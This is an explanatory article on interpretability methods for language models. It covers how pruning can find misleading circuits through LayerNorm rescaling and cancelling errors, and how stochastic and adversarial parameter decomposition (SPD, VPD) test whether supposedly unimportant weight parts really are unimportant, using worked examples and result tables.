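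Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points, and the resulting circuits generalised differently. On the task with two people, 77 runs reached the target loss. In the sentences used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matched the first name or the one opposite in gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits gave that pronoun a probability near zero. Those circuits must have relied on the second name, which the full model evidently did not.

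Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their mean activations, as Gao and colleagues did. In hindsight, Drori thought that using means might have been more faithful, although the "he" or "she" circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. The nonsense result therefore does not carry over directly to the original circuits. Drori also says the experiments show a flaw in pruning, the method researchers use to extract circuits, but reveal little about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

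Other evidence for sparse training comes from individual weights instead of pruned circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many nonzero weights in sparse models, including one of Gao's models and one of Drori's, can be interpreted individually, and that this is not true of dense models. It is an open question whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits under a stricter pruning test.

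### How LayerNorm enlarges small contributions

Part of the trouble comes from LayerNorm, whose rescaling also contributes to self-repair. Pruning removes most of a network's nodes at once, so the rescaling can be much larger than after the removal of a single head. Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and that everything else in the stream has a length of 10 at right angles to it. Pruning keeps two of the 20 nodes and nearly nothing else. For simplicity, let LayerNorm divide by the length itself:

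| | Full model | Pruned circuit | Pruned circuit with the full model's divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the direction of the right answer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length of everything else | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divisor | 10.2 | 0.54 | 10.2 |
| Right answer's share after division | 0.196 | 0.371 | 0.020 |

The pruned circuit has only a tenth of the original support for the answer, but after the division it favours the answer nearly twice as strongly as the full model does. Using the full model's divisor would correctly leave its support at a tenth of the original.

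When Drori repeated the pruning with LayerNorm's divisors fixed at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. In a larger model, they generalised better to sentences with two people of the same gender, but in a smaller one they generalised worse. Drori had tuned the pruning settings separately for each case, which may explain some of the difference. Still, holding LayerNorm fixed does not seem to solve the problem completely.

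### Removals whose errors cancel

Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing activations out of their normal range should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is reasonable when a researcher decides in advance what to remove. But pruning chooses what to remove based on the effect on the loss, so it will tend to find the cases where ablation helps.

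A model's margin of 2 might be the sum of contributions from five components: K adds 2, P adds 5, Q subtracts 4, R adds 3 and S subtracts 4.

| Components removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| P | −3 |
| Q | 6 |
| P, Q, R and S | 2 |
| P and R | −6 |
| Q and S | 10 |
| K | 0 |

A search for the smallest circuit will keep only K, because removing the other four components leaves the margin at exactly 2. K alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0, since the margin drops to 0 without it. Yet removing P alone makes the model give the wrong answer. Removing all four together looks harmless only because their errors of −5, +4, −3 and +4 cancel.

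Such coincidences are easier to find when there are more components. Twenty removable components give over a million combinations, and a real network has thousands of components. Pruning may also solve the nonsense task this way. Every node makes every word slightly more or less likely, so pruning can search for a set of nodes whose combined effect happens to favour "is" after male names and "when" after female ones.

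### Removing parts of the weights by random amounts

The experimenter can detect this coincidence by removing P, Q, R and S in many different combinations instead of all at once. If they were unimportant, the margin would stay near 2 for every combination. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) turns this idea into a training method, SPD, which learns both how to divide a network into parts and which parts matter on each input.

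The parts are pieces of weight matrices. SPD writes each matrix W approximately as a sum,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

where each term is a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, one part computes the number v · x and writes that amount of the vector u. It therefore reads one direction and writes one direction, but these can involve many neurons, so removing a part can take away their joint contribution, much as removing a direction does.

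An earlier method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, also divided a network's weights into components, but each component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many would be active on each input. SPD avoids both problems by using rank-one parts and training a separate function to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each part on each input. During training it multiplies the part by

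m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole. A part with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully intact, and one with g = 0.4 keeps between 40 and 100 per cent of its strength.

Training then requires the network with partly removed parts to reproduce the original output, which pushes the importance of needed parts up. It also penalizes the sum of |g|ᵖ, where p is a positive number, which pushes every importance down. In the example above, suppose that K has g = 1 and the other four components have g = 0. The margin still averages 2 over many random draws, but it varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The output is therefore often badly wrong, and training has to raise the importance of the other components.

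Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and SPD recovered those mechanisms. They had not yet applied it to a language model. Each part that SPD finds belongs to one weight matrix, so researchers must group parts afterwards to describe a mechanism that spans several layers.

### Choosing the removals to do the most damage

Random removals become a weaker test as the number of parts grows. Suppose a method marks 1,000 parts as unimportant, but half each add 0.02 to the margin and the other half each subtract 0.02. Their contributions cancel in the intact model. Removing each part by a random amount typically changes the margin by only about 0.18, because most of the errors cancel again. But removing only the 500 parts that add to the margin lowers it by 10.

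Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the output differ as much as possible from the original. They call the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* illustrates the goal with the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that does not need this fact, the model should behave the same with or without the weights that store it.

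The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts for its 24 weight matrices, but the decomposition used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. The other 29,000 or so were spare capacity in the decomposition, not unused weights in the network. A second transformer predicts the importance of each part from the model's activations. Its layer sizes imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

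Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on its parts. They also report how much of the original training it would have taken to do equally well:

| Weights in use | Loss per token | Share of training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
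| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important parts therefore account for most of what the model learned, as measured by loss, but the last few tenths of a nat of improvement took most of its training. Much of what the model learned late may depend on parts that VPD leaves out.

VPD seems to avoid feature splitting, which can make SAE features look weaker than the information they carry. When the team varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed about the same. The masks discourage splitting because, if VPD split a part into several narrow versions and marked only one as important on each input, the masks would often leave the others switched on, and the output would be too large.

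*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares VPD with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active features from a large dictionary. According to its appendices, 57 per cent of the features in a small transcoder had more than one counterpart in a dictionary eight times as large, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD.

However, the parts depend partly on the random seed. The team matched each part in one decomposition with the most similar part in another that differed only in its seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions the parts write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way agreed more closely, averaging 0.61 for one design and 0.81 for another. The team suspects that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, which would fit with the fact that many arrangements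 of weights compute the same function.

### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to find circuits for single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team kept the parts fixed and searched for the fewest that would preserve this prediction. One search had to withstand random and adversarial removals, and it kept 150 parts. Another used only one fixed set of removals, as ordinary pruning does, and it kept six. The table shows the probability of "her" when each circuit faces different removals of the other parts:

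| Removal of the other parts | Circuit of 6 parts | Circuit of 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of removals | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| By random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| By an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The adversary finds combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that reduce the probability of "her" almost to zero. Without it, a researcher would have little reason to doubt the six-part circuit, which offers an appealing explanation of the prediction. Four of the parts carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two respond to "lost" and favour words such as "her". The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess", and it passes the test with random removals.

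Both circuits are more confident than the full model when the removals are fixed or random. Bushnaq and colleagues think the six parts are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress the other words that the rest of the network would predict. Fixed removal eliminates these competing predictions, much as it does when a circuit's faithfulness exceeds 1.

A second example includes a check that does not rely on the adversary. In the sequence "< u , v", the intact model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain parts of the second layer's attention output lowers this to 0.015, so those parts clearly matter. When the team removed the same parts from the pruned circuit, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial removal, consistent with the intact model, but stayed near 1 under fixed removal.

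Bushnaq and colleagues expect that fixed removal misled much of the earlier work that used masks to find circuits. The problem should be worse for methods that optimise the final score directly. Building a circuit by ranking neurons, as with the 200-neuron agreement circuit in Llama, leaves less freedom to exploit cancellation, though the circuit could still benefit from it by chance. Researchers could test for this by letting an adversary choose which neurons outside the circuit to ablate.

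### Limits on the adversary

An adversary with complete freedom would also reject good circuits. Networks can hold more mechanisms than they have neurons, and the inactive mechanisms then add a little noise to each computation. The 1,000 small parts in the earlier example could be this kind of noise. They have no systematic effect on the answer, but an adversary that knows which of them happen to help on one text can remove those and shift the margin by 10.

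In evaluation, the adversary must therefore use the same removals for every text in a batch. If the signs of the 1,000 contributions differ at random on another text, removing the same 500 parts typically changes the margin there by only about 0.45. But a real flaw in the decomposition would change the margin in the same direction on many texts. During training, the adversary carries its choices over from batch to batch, which also limits how closely it can fit any one text.

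Even with this restriction, the decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The divergence between the original output and the output after the removals grows quickly with the number of steps the adversary takes:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of parts that VPD marks as unimportant can therefore change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a weakness, but they do not know how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which removals someone might actually want to make. For example, a researcher who deletes a model's knowledge of biology needs its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same, and is unlikely to remove a combination tuned to random noise. The size of a circuit such as the one for "her" then depends partly on how much robustness researchers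 choose to require, since a stronger adversary would probably require more than 150 parts.

### Parts that can replace each other

The rule that unimportant parts can go in any combination deals well with cancellation, but less well with substitutes. The table applies three tests to two parts, A and B, which both have an activation of 1, and lists the parts that each test would report as important:

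| Output | Removing one part at a time | Keeping the fewest parts under fixed removal | Allowing any combination of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + A − B | Both | Neither | Both |
| Minimum of A and B | Both | Both | Both |
| Sum of A and B | Both | Both | Both |
| Maximum of A and B | Neither | One | One |

In the first row, A and B cancel each other out. Fixed removal can discard both, but the stricter rule counts both as important because removing either one alone changes the output. That is the right warning for anyone who wants to edit the network, but it doesn't mean the task needs A and B, since the network could do without the pair.

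In the last row, A and B can replace each other. If both are marked unimportant, an adversary can remove both and the output falls to 0, so the rule does show that at least one of them matters. But marking either one as important is enough to keep the output at 1 whatever happens to the other. Here A is marked important, so the penalty on importance pushes B's score to 0, the same score as a part that does nothing.

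The result can also depend on the penalties. Suppose that the output reaches its full value as soon as the strengths of A and B add up to 1. Giving both an importance of 0.5 would then satisfy the rule. With p = 2, the penalty for this is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for giving a single part an importance of 1. With p = 0.4, the penalty for sharing is about 1.5, so marking one part is favoured. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, which would favour sharing at first and marking a single part later. VPD also penalises parts that are important on many inputs, which could lead it to mark A on some inputs and B on others.

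A dormant backup is even harder to handle. In the earlier formula q + (1 − q) × b, q is the strength of the main component and b is the strength of its backup. If the backup is marked as important, b stays at 1 and the output is q + (1 − q) = 1 for every value of q. The main component can then be marked as unimportant, although it produces the whole output in the intact model. Real backups are usually imperfect, so relying on one would reduce accuracy somewhat, which should favour the main component.

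The name movers in GPT-2 small would make a good test. Researchers could decompose the model, fit the importances on the task with Mary and John, and see whether the important parts belong to the name movers or to their backups. They could then remove those parts and fit the importances again, much as conditional co-ablation removes known heads before looking for others. Any substitutes that scored 0 in the first fit should score higher in the second, while parts irrelevant to the task should stay near 0.
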